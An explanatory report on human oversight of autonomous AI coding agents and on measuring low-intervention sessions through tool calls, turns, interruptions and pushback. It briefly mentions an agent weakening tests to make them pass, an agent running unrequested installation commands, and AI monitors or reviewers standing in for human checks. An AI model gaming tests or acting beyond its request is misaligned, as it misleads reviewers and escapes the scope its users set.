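# Human oversight of long autonomous AI coding sessions: how low-intervention runs are measured, and what happens when AI-written code is accepted unmodified

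## What happens in an autonomous coding session, and where can a person step in?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop until it stops or someone stops it. A tool is an action the surrounding program offers the model, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command, and each use of a tool is a tool call. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent by its having such tools. Well-known coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and the Copilot cloud agent from the code-hosting site GitHub. One instruction can set off dozens of tool calls. People supervise the work by approving some of it beforehand, halting it while it runs, or checking it afterwards.

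Earlier coding assistants proposed the next line or few lines in the file the programmer had open, and the programmer pressed a key to accept the proposal or kept typing. Because each proposal was short and appeared where the programmer was already looking, reading and accepting it were almost a single step. OpenAI says agents can now review a repository (a project's stored files and their history), run commands and use development tools, which people once had to do themselves. Anthropic describes the user of Claude Code as someone who directs an agent through technical work. With an agent, the person spends their time stating the goal, watching, and judging code they did not write. Reading that code is now a separate task, which the person can do carefully, do hastily or skip.

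### One session from request to merge

Anthropic's developer documentation gives a small example of the loop. A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of login code. Automated tests are small programs that run parts of the software and compare the result with the expected one. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads auth.ts and the test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. All three pass. The agent reports that it has fixed the bug and that the tests pass, and the loop ends because this last output contains no tool call. The agent has made five tool calls in response to one message.

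Larger jobs follow the same pattern at greater length. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with the agent using the result of each tool call to choose the next. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of logged sessions from open-source developers, describes a similar order in which agents tend to read and search first, then edit and run build commands, and often finish by recording or uploading the result.

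A turn is everything the agent does between a human message and the moment it stops. It may stop because it has finished, has a question, or has been interrupted by the person. A session is a series of turns in one conversation, so a later request can build on files the agent has already read. Sources define "turn" differently, which matters when comparing published counts. Anthropic's glossary counts the agent's complete response as one turn, but its developer guide counts each pass through the model, which gives the login example four turns. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Code and Codex logs, calls a single pass a "step" and the whole response to a task a "request". Session logs also contain messages that no person typed, such as the notes Claude Code inserts when a file has changed on disk. Only text that a person typed is a human message.

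An agent can also pass part of the job to a subagent, a second AI agent with its own working memory. The subagent returns a summary to the main conversation, but its tool calls don't appear there. Someone who follows only the main conversation therefore sees what the subagent reported but little of how it did the work.

Because the agent runs commands on a real computer, many products confine it to a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses those commands can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask first. In the setting OpenAI recommends for projects under version control, Codex reads and edits files and runs commands inside the working folder without asking, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. A sandbox works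 even when nobody is paying attention, but it doesn't check the quality of the code, so it won't stop a mistaken edit to a permitted file.

At the end of the turn, the fix exists only as altered files in the programmer's folder. The next stage happens in git, the program most projects use to track versions. A commit records a version of the project in its history, and a diff shows the difference between two versions. The basic diff command compares the working folder with the last commit, according to a summary by GFZ Potsdam (2021), a German research centre. The programmer can commit the fix or ask the agent to do it.

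In a shared project, the commit usually sits on a branch, a separate line of development, until someone opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add it to the main line. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a page with the description, comments, commits, diff and results of automated checks. Colleagues discuss the change there, the author revises it, and someone either merges it into the project or closes the pull request. The discussion includes code review, which the university lecture slides *Code Review* define as systematic reading of code by at least one person who did not write it, with the emphasis on what tests cannot cover. According to the slides, the reader should be someone else because authors cannot see the flaws in their own code.

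Some agents do most of these steps in the background. GitHub's cloud agent can start from a written bug report, study the repository, make a plan and change the code on a branch. According to GitHub, the person then reviews the diff and creates a pull request. The diff may therefore be the first part of the work that anyone sees.

### Where a person can act

A person can first step in before the agent writes any code. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and explores, then presents a written plan, and edits normally stay blocked until the person approves it. The plan is short and mostly in ordinary language, so a reader can notice that the agent has misunderstood the request, picked a design the team has already ruled out, or means to change files it should leave alone. The reader can then rewrite the plan or send the agent back to work on it. Reviewing a plan cannot catch mistakes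 in code that has not been written, and the later edits may not match what was approved. The same approval can also determine how much of the later work the person sees. According to Anthropic, the person can approve the plan and check each edit by hand, or approve it and continue in "auto mode", where a second model reviews the agent's actions in the person's place.

A permission prompt asks the person to approve one action before the agent carries it out. This is the only point at which someone can stop a particular harmful command, such as one that deletes files or sends data to an unknown server, before it has any effect. If the person refuses, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A prompt shows little beyond a single action, so a person can approve several edits that each look sensible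 but together break the program. Approving a test run also does not mean the person has judged the code being tested. Prompts appear only for actions that the settings do not auto-approve, and Claude Code now starts its interactive terminal sessions in auto mode. Anthropic warns that this mode does not replace review on sensitive operations.

Interruption means halting the agent in the middle of a turn. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for a new instruction. The person can also type a correction without halting the agent, which reads it in the same turn once the current tool calls finish. Baumann and colleagues reproduce a typical interruption, in which a user asked for a change to a README file, the agent began running installation commands, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Interrupting can stop a turn that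 is visibly going wrong, but it does not undo what the agent has already done. Claude Code can restore the files it edited from snapshots, but it cannot reverse changes to a remote database or a deployed service, and it does not reliably undo what shell commands did to local files.

Anthropic argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. That is a reasonable standard for long runs, since few people could usefully judge a hundred approval prompts in a row. But it depends on the programmer watching and on problems showing up on the screen, which doesn't happen when the programmer is away or the problem is inside a subagent's work.

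After the agent's turn ends, the person can push back with a message that corrects the agent's work, rejects it or reports a failure. Baumann and colleagues give an example of each. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available data field. Another reverted the agent's committed work and asked for a completely different approach. In a third session, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. The screenshot suggests that pushback is good at catching faults that appear when someone tries the program, including faults the tests missed, but it is poor at catching those that stay hidden in ordinary use, such as a security hole that opens only on unusual input. A person can also send many corrections without reading any of the code.

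Reading the diff is the first check that shows a person the whole change at once. Anthropic suggests a setting that accepts file edits automatically to people who prefer to review changes afterwards in an editor or with git. OpenAI tells Codex users to treat Codex's suggestions like any other pull request, running targeted checks and reviewing the diffs. A careful reader can find faulty logic, leftover code and changes that nobody asked for. The tests need reading too, because an agent told to make them pass can do so by weakening them. Microsoft asks reviewers, in its *Reviewer Guidance*, to read every changed line and check that new or altered tests are correct. A diff shows only what changed, so a reader needs to know the surrounding code to notice what is missing. It also doesn't show a command that sent data elsewhere without altering a file.

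The last step is review of the pull request, where a second person can look at the change without the requester's assumptions. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the agent's work does not count, and another reviewer must approve it. By default, GitHub also holds back a project's automated workflows on such a pull request until a person allows them to run, since workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets. The reviewer is well placed to spot a misread business rule or a design that will be hard to maintain, but ordinarily sees only the proposed change and its description. These leave out most of the session, including what the programmer asked for along the way, which commands the agent ran, and what it tried and abandoned.

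The reviewer can also be an AI. GitHub announced in September that administrators can let its AI reviewer's approval count toward the number a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. When it is on, a pull request can meet the approval requirement without a person having read it.

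### Approving, keeping and merging

People speak loosely of "accepting" AI-written code, and the word covers three different events.

Approving an action means letting one tool call go ahead, and the agent may rewrite the same lines several times afterwards. Keeping code unchanged means committing the agent's lines as the agent left them. Researchers establish this by comparing two versions of the text. The comparison cannot show whether anyone read the code, because a programmer who studied every line and found no fault leaves the same record as one who never looked. Merging without review means that a change becomes part of the project although nobody has examined the proposal. This describes the project's procedure and does not depend on what happened during the session.

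Suppose a programmer gives an agent the login task on three different days. On Monday she approves every permission prompt, rewrites the agent's code because she dislikes it, and has a colleague review the pull request before the merge. She has approved actions, but she hasn't kept the code unchanged or merged it without review. On Tuesday the agent works in a sandbox and never asks for permission. She reads the diff, finds nothing to improve and commits it unchanged, and her colleague reviews it. Of the three, she has only kept the code unchanged. On Wednesday the agent again works without permission prompts, a formatting program rearranges most of its lines just before the commit, and she merges the change without anyone having opened the diff. This time she has only merged without review. A line-by-line comparison of the agent's code with the commit would show heavy changes, even though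 no person had looked at the code.

The Wednesday case is especially hard for outsiders to recognise because a project's history records reviews and comments, but not whether anyone read the code. The pull request would have looked the same if she had read the diff in her editor before merging.

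## How can a session with many tool calls and few human messages be defined and measured?

Claude Code and Codex log each session by default. According to Zhu and colleagues, these logs contain timestamped records of the person's messages, the agent's output, and its tool calls and their results. Researchers can use the logs to measure how much the agent did between human messages, which a project's git history does not show. A low-intervention run is a turn or session in which the agent did a lot and the person typed little. To make this definition measurable, researchers have to choose what to count and set a threshold.

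An invented session makes these choices easier to compare. A programmer sends an agent four messages in one afternoon. She asks how the payment code works, and the agent makes 9 tool calls in 2 minutes. She asks it to move that code to a new library, and it makes 160 calls over 95 minutes before she presses Escape to stop it. She explains what it got wrong, and it makes 11 calls in 6 minutes. Then she asks for tests, and it makes 32 calls in 18 minutes. She approves each action individually in the first turn, then turns on auto-approve for the rest of the session. In total, the agent makes 212 tool calls and works for 121 minutes.

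### Seven measures of one session

| Measure | Formula | In the invented session |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per human message | all tool calls ÷ human messages | 212 ÷ 4 = 53 |
| Longest run of tool calls | most tool calls between one human message and the next | 160 |
| Turn duration | time the agent stops − time it starts | 2, 95, 6 and 18 minutes (mean 30.25, median 12) |
| Share of model calls triggered by a tool result | model calls that follow a tool result ÷ all model calls | 211 ÷ 215 = 98.1% |
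| Interruptions per turn | interrupted turns ÷ all turns | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
| Interventions per session | (interruptions + pushback messages) ÷ sessions | 2, or 1 if the halt and the explanation after it count as one event |
| Share of sessions on auto-approve | sessions on auto-approve ÷ all sessions | 0% or 100%, depending on how the study treats a change of setting midway |

Tool calls per human message is the most literal measure of "many calls, few messages", but the mean of 53 is not close to the count for any of the four turns. Only one turn exceeds 50 calls, and the other three average 17. A study that selected sessions with more than 50 calls per message would include this one because of a single turn. The ratio can also fail to reveal a long run. If the programmer had ended the afternoon with eight short questions that the agent answered without tools, the mean would drop to 17.7,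 although the 95-minute turn would be the same.

The ratio also gives every message equal weight, although a correction changes what the agent does next and an approval mostly lets it continue. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Equip*, had coding agents speed up programs for graphics processors in 16 long sessions. One of the researchers sorted the 162 human messages by purpose and counted 30 approvals and 19 corrections.

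Unlike the mean, the longest run of tool calls without a human message stays the same when a person sends extra messages elsewhere in the session. However, a session with one 160-call run gets the same value as a session with ten such runs. The longest run can also differ from the number of calls in the longest turn, because a person can type a correction that the agent reads without stopping. If the programmer had done so after the 70th call of a 160-call turn, the turn would still contain 160 calls, but the longest run would be 90.

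Zhu and colleagues classify each step, or single pass through the model, as user-initiated if its new input begins with a human message and tool-initiated if it begins with a tool result. The share of model calls triggered by a tool result is based on this distinction. It matters to engineers who run the models because a tool result usually comes back within seconds, while a person may take hours to reply.

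As a measure of autonomy, this share distinguishes poorly between moderate and long runs. When an agent makes one tool call at a time and finishes normally, a turn with *k* tool calls has *k* tool-initiated steps out of *k* + 1. Nine calls therefore give 90%, 53 give 98% and 160 give 99%. (The invented session has 215 steps, not 216, because the interruption cancels a tool call before its result reaches the model.) The share can also be high when many runs are very short. Zhu and colleagues report averages of 73.6 tool-initiated and 8.9 user-initiated steps per session, which works out at 89%, but the median request in their dataset led to only two tool calls. The share also misses messages that a person types while the agent is working, because each goes to the model with the next tool result and the step counts as tool-initiated.

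Interruptions per turn is a count of definite acts, but people interrupt for many reasons. When Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, while 7% came from people who already had enough help to continue alone. The rate also depends on the denominator, since a long turn gives a person more chances to interrupt. The programmer's one interruption is one in four turns, one in 212 tool calls, or one in about two hours of agent work. If a user moves from short turns to long ones, the rate per turn can rise while the rate per tool call falls.

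The number of interventions per session includes both interruptions and pushback. Interruptions are marked in the log, but someone has to judge whether a message is pushback. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues used a small language model to make that judgment, choosing it over a more accurate but much more expensive one. They tested it on 100 messages with labels agreed by two people. The model chose the right category (one of three kinds of pushback, or none) for 67 messages, and correctly judged whether the message was pushback at all for 79. The two people, working separately, had agreed on that simpler question for 94% of messages. An error on about one message in five may be tolerable when comparing large groups of sessions, if errors are about equally common in each group, but it is too high a rate for classifying a single session.

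The share of sessions on auto-approve captures a setting but doesn't measure what the person did afterwards. In the invented session, 203 of the 212 tool calls (96%) ran without a permission prompt, but a study that recorded only the opening setting would class the session as manually approved. A change in the product's default also changes what the figure means. When Anthropic measured auto-approval in early 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, so users on auto-approve had chosen it. Now that its interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode, the same figure would include everyone who left the default alone.

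### Counting messages, tool calls and turns

Any formula that uses the number of human messages depends on separating what a person typed from what software inserted, because agent logs can label both as user messages. Suppose the log of the invented session contains six automatic reminders. A script that mistakes them for human messages counts ten messages instead of four. The mean then falls from 53 tool calls per message to 21.2, which is below a threshold of 50 and even one of 25.

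Oliaro and colleagues published their rules for reading their logs. They count a user message as human unless it is a tool result, a system reminder or an injection from a Stop hook. In their sessions, the Stop hook checked whether the agent had met the goal each time it tried to end its turn. If the agent had not, the hook sent it back to work with a list of what was missing, which happened 59 times. They count each tool call once, even if it reappears in a summary of the earlier conversation, and they count subagents' calls separately before attributing them to the main session.

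The number of tool calls per human message in the same logs depends heavily on the counting rules. The agents made 11,532 tool calls, 8,791 in the main sessions and 2,741 in subagents. That is 71 calls per human message with subagents included and 54 without them. Counting the 59 returns from the Stop hook as human messages would have lowered these figures to 52 and 40.

Subagents' tool calls belong in a session's total if the study measures how much work followed from one instruction, but not if it measures how much activity a person watching the main conversation could have seen.

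The Stop hook also makes it harder to say when a turn ends. When the hook sends an agent back to work, the turn has ended by one definition but continues by another, because no person has regained control. Questions from the agent raise the same difficulty. Anthropic counts a question from Claude as the end of a turn, while SWE-chat counts it as another tool call and continues the turn until the agent gives its response. If the agent had paused halfway through the 160 calls to offer the programmer a choice of two designs, Anthropic's definition would produce two turns of about 80 calls each, and SWE-chat's would produce one turn of 160 calls with a human decision in the middle. If the log recorded her answer as a tool result, a rule that discards tool results would also discard her decision.

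Tool calls vary in how much work they do. An agent can change forty files with forty edits, or with a single command that runs a script. It can also request several tool calls in one step. If the agent in the invented session had paired its calls wherever it could, it would still have made 212 tool calls, but in 110 steps instead of 215. Comparisons between products need particular care. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex often uses a tool that sends input to a running command or waits for it to finish. This tool accounts for about 61,000 of the 253,000 Codex calls with complete timings, so roughly a quarter of those calls may involve little new work. A threshold of 50 tool calls will therefore select somewhat different behaviour in Codex and in Claude Code.

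### Sessions, idle time and averages

Researchers also have to choose where a session begins and ends. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analytics company's analysis of Claude Code use, defines a session as one continuous run of the program. If the programmer closed Claude Code after the 160-call turn and carried on the next morning in a new run, that definition would give two sessions, with 84.5 and 21.5 tool calls per human message. Joining the two runs would give the original 53. If the resumed log repeats the earlier conversation, the researcher also has to remove the duplicates, for instance by matching tool call identifiers.

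People leave sessions open for hours or days, so a session's elapsed time mostly reflects how long they were away. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the average session lasted 8.2 hours, and 92% of the total time was spent waiting for the person. When they capped each wait at one hour, the average fell to 1.8 hours. Baumann and colleagues exclude every idle period longer than two minutes from session time.

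Turns can also include idle time. Jellyfish Research distinguishes a turn's wall-clock minutes from its active minutes, in which the program showed some sign of activity. One agent in its sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for a project's automated checks to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced no output. Both turns rank among the longest by wall-clock time, though neither agent was doing hours of independent programming. The wall-clock formula also adds one minute to every duration, so its minimum result is one minute. The median Jellyfish published is also one minute, so it doesn't show whether a typical turn takes five seconds or fifty.

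Most turns are short and a few are extremely long, so the mean describes neither well. Among the requests Zhu and colleagues studied, the mean was 10.8 tool calls and the median was 2, while one request in a hundred led to at least 113. Anthropic focuses on the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, because it regards the longest turns as the best guide to ambitious use. A percentile that high can move when the mix of users changes, even if no individual works differently. Anthropic gives this as a possible reason for a fall in its figure after the number of Claude Code users doubled within weeks.

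A study can measure how much of the agents' work takes place in long runs by dividing the number of tool calls in turns above its threshold by the total number of tool calls. Neither a mean nor a percentile shows this share. In the invented session, one turn in four exceeds 50 calls, but that turn contains 75% of the tool calls and 79% of the agent's working time. Someone deciding how much code to review would probably find the 75% more useful than the one-in-four figure, because it reflects how much work was done without guidance.

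### Why turn duration and METR's time horizon measure different things

Turn duration is easy to understand and extract from a log, but Anthropic calls it an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A more capable model may finish the same job sooner, and subagents working in parallel shorten the turn further, while harder tasks lengthen it. The average could therefore stay stable even if people were giving much larger jobs to much faster agents.

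A turn's duration also depends on how fast the provider runs the model. Anthropic mentions a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly as usual. Zhu and colleagues found that generating output takes about 40% of the time the agent spends on a request, with tools accounting for most of the rest. At that proportion, fast mode would cut the 95-minute turn to about 72 minutes, but the agent would still make 160 tool calls on one instruction, and the programmer would supervise it no more closely. Similarly, a slow test suite or an overloaded computer would lengthen the turn without changing the level of supervision.

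Turn duration also differs from the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with 50% probability, where length means the time a skilled person would need. It therefore measures the difficulty of the task, not the agent's running time. In the invented session, the agent took 95 minutes to move the payment code, but the log would not show whether a skilled programmer would have needed half an hour or two days.

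The conditions differ too. Anthropic describes METR's test as an idealised setting without human interaction or real-world consequences, whereas in actual use Claude stops to ask questions and people interrupt it. Anthropic still compares METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turns, about 42 minutes, and suggests that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Baumann and colleagues similarly compare turns of 55 minutes with a later METR figure of 12 hours. The gap in hours is weak support for that conclusion, since an agent may well need only 42 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours. Sessions by Anthropic's own staff are better evidence, because their success rate on the hardest tasks rose while interventions became rarer.

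### What a lack of messages does not prove

A person can supervise an agent closely without typing anything. During the 95-minute turn, the programmer may have read each edit as it appeared and stopped the agent at the first serious mistake, or she may have been away until the 94th minute and then noticed that something was wrong. The log would be identical in both cases, because her interruption shows only that she was there at the end of the turn.

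A message count also omits supervision through approvals. Someone who answers a permission prompt before each of 160 actions can refuse any of them without typing a message. The logs do not always record these decisions clearly. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues compared the time from a tool request to its result with the time the tool ran, and found a total difference of about 78 hours across their dataset. They suspect that approvals, by a person or by software, explain some of the longest delays, but the 78 hours also include start-up time and other overhead.

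People may also review the work in places the log doesn't cover. Anthropic receives individual requests from agents that other companies build on its models, and it notes that an agent that seems to act alone may have a person checking every action before it takes effect. Similarly, a programmer may read the diff in her editor after the session has ended, which the log wouldn't record.

Before their sessions with human guidance, Oliaro and colleagues built an agent that worked in a repeating loop, with no human-written text in its prompts. Tool calls per human message is undefined for this run because there were no human messages. Yet people intervened three times by restoring an earlier state, which discarded 117 rounds of work. The run's duration would also be misleading, because it lasted 4.2 days but the model was active for only about 62 hours. Its login credentials then expired, and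 the surrounding program kept re-testing old versions until someone stopped it.

For these reasons, a low-intervention run is best understood as one with little recorded guidance. To determine whether it also had little oversight, a researcher needs other evidence, such as approval records, editor activity, screen recordings or interviews.

### Scoring autonomy without counting messages

Some researchers ask a language model to judge how independently an agent is acting. Anthropic did this for 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. It cannot reliably link these calls into sessions. Claude read the context of each call and scored it from 1 to 10, with higher scores when the agent seemed to be operating independently rather than following explicit human instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. For example, automated checks on the health of computer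 systems averaged 8.0, and retrieving patients' medical records on request averaged 3.2.

Such a score can reflect who made the decisions, which a count of messages cannot. An agent that carries out a programmer's detailed 160-step plan has less autonomy in this sense than one that decides on its own to sell a company's shares with a single tool call. However, Anthropic left the meaning of each level to Claude's general judgment, and it advises using the scores only to compare actions with each other. In a related classification, manual checks nearly always confirmed Claude's judgment that no person was involved in a tool call, but Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

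Researchers can also assess an agent without running it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) do this by reading the agent's orchestration code, the software that passes inputs and outputs between the language model, its tools and the user. They score five attributes, each on a three-level scale. Two concern impact: which actions the agent can take and how far its environment confines it. The other three concern oversight: whether interactions between agents follow a fixed course or can continue without limit, how often the agent consults a person, and how well a person can observe it.

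Consulting a person is the attribute closest to the session measures. Cihon and colleagues examined AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. A developer using AutoGen can set an agent to seek human input after every step, to continue until someone ends the run, or never to wait for human input. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen and placed seven in the most autonomous category on this attribute, where agents never consult the user.

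Cihon and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human consultation, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools outside the framework, which makes the range of possible actions hard to establish from the code. One program can also combine an agent that talks to the user with others that work unattended in the background. Cihon and colleagues leave open the harder question of whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click.

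Code inspection takes little effort, avoids the risk of running an unfamiliar agent, and could cover thousands of open-source projects. But it measures the autonomy that a program permits. Claude Code, for example, has the same orchestration code whether the user must approve every action or none. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly treats the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. Users of a coding agent take part in that decision every time they change a setting or walk away from the screen, so only data from sessions can show how much autonomy the agent exercised.

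### Setting a threshold that others can check

Researchers and companies have not agreed on a threshold for a low-intervention run, or even on what to measure. GitKraken, which makes tools for git, bases its *Agent Autonomy Score* on how often a developer runs sessions with at least 10 tool calls. VirtusLab's checklist for companies adopting AI uses the same name for the percentage of tasks that an agent completes without human intervention. The invented session easily meets GitKraken's 10-call minimum, but the 160-call task lowers the agent's score on VirtusLab's measure because the programmer had to step in.

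Jellyfish Research studies the longest 0.1% of turns. One turn in a thousand will therefore always qualify, however closely people supervise their agents, and the minimum length changes with the dataset. Jellyfish also labels a turn "low supervision" if the person was active for no more than 30% of the time. That share depends heavily on the length of the turn. One minute of human activity is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 95-minute turn. This may explain part of the strong link Jellyfish found between long turns and low supervision.

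For readers to check a threshold, a study must state the number, the measure it applies to, and whether it applies to turns or sessions. It must explain how it identified human messages and how it treated reminders, hook messages and answers to the agent's questions. It must also state whether it counted subagents' calls, how it removed duplicate calls, what ends a turn, and how it handled idle time and resumed sessions. It should describe which sessions it included, because studies differ on this. Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions covers only interactive use, whereas Jellyfish did not separate interactive sessions from those started by scripts. The study should also report approval settings and product defaults, because they determine how often a person had a chance to intervene without typing a message.

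The results should include the median and upper percentiles alongside any mean, the share of all tool calls that fall in runs above the threshold, and the same figures for a few higher and lower thresholds. The other thresholds show whether a finding that holds at 50 tool calls disappears at 40 or 60. The best safeguard is to publish the counts for each turn, so that other researchers can apply their own threshold to the same sessions. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of messages and tool results from their public dataset to protect privacy, but kept the times and text lengths. Oliaro and colleagues released their scripts and complete logs.

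## How long do coding agents run without a person, and how often do people intervene?

Half of coding agents' turns end within about a minute, while one in a thousand lasts longer than 42 to 94 minutes, depending on the study. People interrupt about 5% to 9% of turns. They correct or reject the agent's work far more often, after nearly half of its turns in one public dataset. These figures come from company telemetry and volunteers' logs, so each describes particular users and products over a limited period.

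### Run lengths

Anthropic tracked turn length across all interactive use of Claude Code from late September 2025 to mid-February 2026. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly every other percentile below the 99th was just as stable. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, then fell to about 42. Anthropic suspects the decline came from the arrival of many new users and from people returning from holiday and replacing hobby projects with narrower work tasks.

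Data from GitHub Copilot make the holiday explanation plausible. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed telemetry from 13.5 million sessions with Copilot's coding agent in two Microsoft code editors. The sessions came from 3.2 million people in the United States during the first week of June 2026. There were fewer sessions at weekends, but they averaged 28 to 34 tool calls, compared with 23 to 29 on weekdays. Part of the difference came from "deep-loop users", the 9% of people whose turns typically contain 20 tool calls and who are more active at weekends. The length of the longest turns can therefore change with the calendar even if people trust the agent as much as before.

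Two more sources count tool calls. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people. For *AgentLogs* (2026), Richards, Horikawa and colleagues collected public logs of cloud agents, which run on GitHub's servers instead of the developer's computer. They use "session" to mean one execution of the agent on one request, which corresponds to a turn.

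| Source | Product and period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile | Mean tool calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code, September 2025 to February 2026 | 45 seconds | 25 to 45 minutes | — |
| Anthropic | Claude Code, October 2025 to April 2026 | — | — | about 10 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Mostly Claude Code, January to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes | 8.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot in code editors, June 2026 | 63 seconds | — | 8.1 |
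| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code at client companies, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes | — |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, September 2025 to June 2026 | — | — | 10.8 |
| Richards and colleagues | Cloud agents, May 2025 to September 2026 | — | — | 45.6 |

For SWE-chat and Copilot, the last column divides all tool calls by all requests. The sources measure turns differently, so small differences between rows mean little. Jellyfish Research includes idle time and sessions started by scripts, which helps explain its long tail. Liu and colleagues probably averaged the turns within each session first, since no single turn can contain the 7.9 model calls they report as the 75th percentile. Their mean turn lasted 6.6 minutes, slightly longer than the 90th percentile of 6.5 minutes, because a few turns were extremely long. Zhu and colleagues' mean of 4.3 minutes per request was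 also well above their typical turn. Their logs cover 43 developers and include the researchers' own work.

Tool-call counts are more consistent. In interactive use, one human message leads to about 8 to 11 tool calls on average across products. The share of model calls that the agent starts itself, by responding to a tool result, is correspondingly similar, at 87% in the Copilot data and about 89% in the logs of Zhu and colleagues.

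Cloud agents make several times as many tool calls per request. A developer hands over a task, and the agent works alone until it opens or updates a pull request. Richards and colleagues gathered 635,886 of these executions from 363,624 tasks in 40,565 public repositories. The average was 1.75 executions per task, or less than one follow-up request. Failed automated checks and security or quality alerts, rather than people, triggered about 2% of executions. Some of the extra tool calls come from the cloud setting, where setup and progress reporting account for 14% of all calls. Nearly all the executions used Copilot's own cloud agent, and the dataset excludes private repositories, where companies do most of their work.

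During a long turn, an agent may be making progress, stuck or waiting. Liu and colleagues sorted turns by their pattern of activity and found that 9% consisted of extended debugging and retrying after failures. These turns typically contained 36 model calls, four times as many as the next longest type. Jellyfish Research attributes much of the length of its longest runs to waiting for test suites, automated checks and outside systems. The longest 0.1% of its turns led to about 20 times as many commits as the shortest 90%. But they lasted at least 94 minutes, compared with a median of one minute, so they probably produced fewer commits per minute.

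### Interruptions and pushback in SWE-chat

The September 2026 version of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions, 229,000 human messages and 2 million tool calls. The sessions come from 589 people who worked in 707 public repositories and had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves the log of each session and links it to the resulting commit. The dataset covers eight widely used coding agents, and Claude Code accounts for 69% of sessions.

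Entire also records which committed lines the agent wrote, and Baumann and colleagues use this to sort sessions into three coding modes. In human-only sessions (25%), the person wrote all the committed code and used the agent for tasks such as explaining code, debugging or running git. In collaborative sessions (34%), the agent wrote some of the committed code but less than 99%. In vibe coding sessions (41%), it wrote at least 99%. The share of vibe coding rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. This definition of vibe coding depends only on who wrote the code, so it includes sessions in which the person checked every line, whereas the term commonly means building software without reading the code.

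Users interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns and pushed back after 45.7%, a combined 50.2%. Both rates were similar in all three coding modes, so people who leave all the writing to the agent still redirect it often. The rates also stayed fairly stable from January to September, even as vibe coding became much more common.

Some of these interruptions did not cut short a run, because the user stepped in before the agent had changed any code. In about 15% of interrupted turns, the last tool call was the one Claude Code uses to present a finished plan, although that tool accounts for only 0.1% of all calls.

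The pushback figure is less certain. It includes messages from people who changed their minds, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", so pushback does not always mean the agent made a mistake. The language model that labelled the messages also disagreed with human judges on 21 of 100 test messages. If it mislabelled pushback and ordinary messages equally often, the true share would be about 43%. If all its errors went in one direction, the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

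SWE-chat also draws on an unusual group, early adopters of a new tool who work on public code. People may use agents differently on a company's private systems. Entire's own repository supplies about 16% of the sessions and can account for most of the messages on a topic. For example, users pushed back in 74% of messages about debugging version-control metadata, but 61% of the messages on that topic came from Entire's repository. The tool saves logs only with a commit, so the dataset omits sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's output. Baumann and colleagues expect this to inflate their estimates of success. It probably also lowers the intervention rates, since people are likely to interrupt or complain before they give up.

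### Do experienced users move from approving to monitoring?

In Anthropic's data, people approve fewer actions and interrupt more as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work, watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong.

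Developers' own accounts give this interpretation some support. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. They stepped in mainly when the agent departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. The survey also found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of work, which suggests that personal habits matter a great deal.

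If habits differ that much, Anthropic's curves may partly compare different people. They cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start, while people who quit Claude Code after a few sessions are counted only among the newcomers. Following the same accounts from their first session to their 750th would show how much individuals changed.

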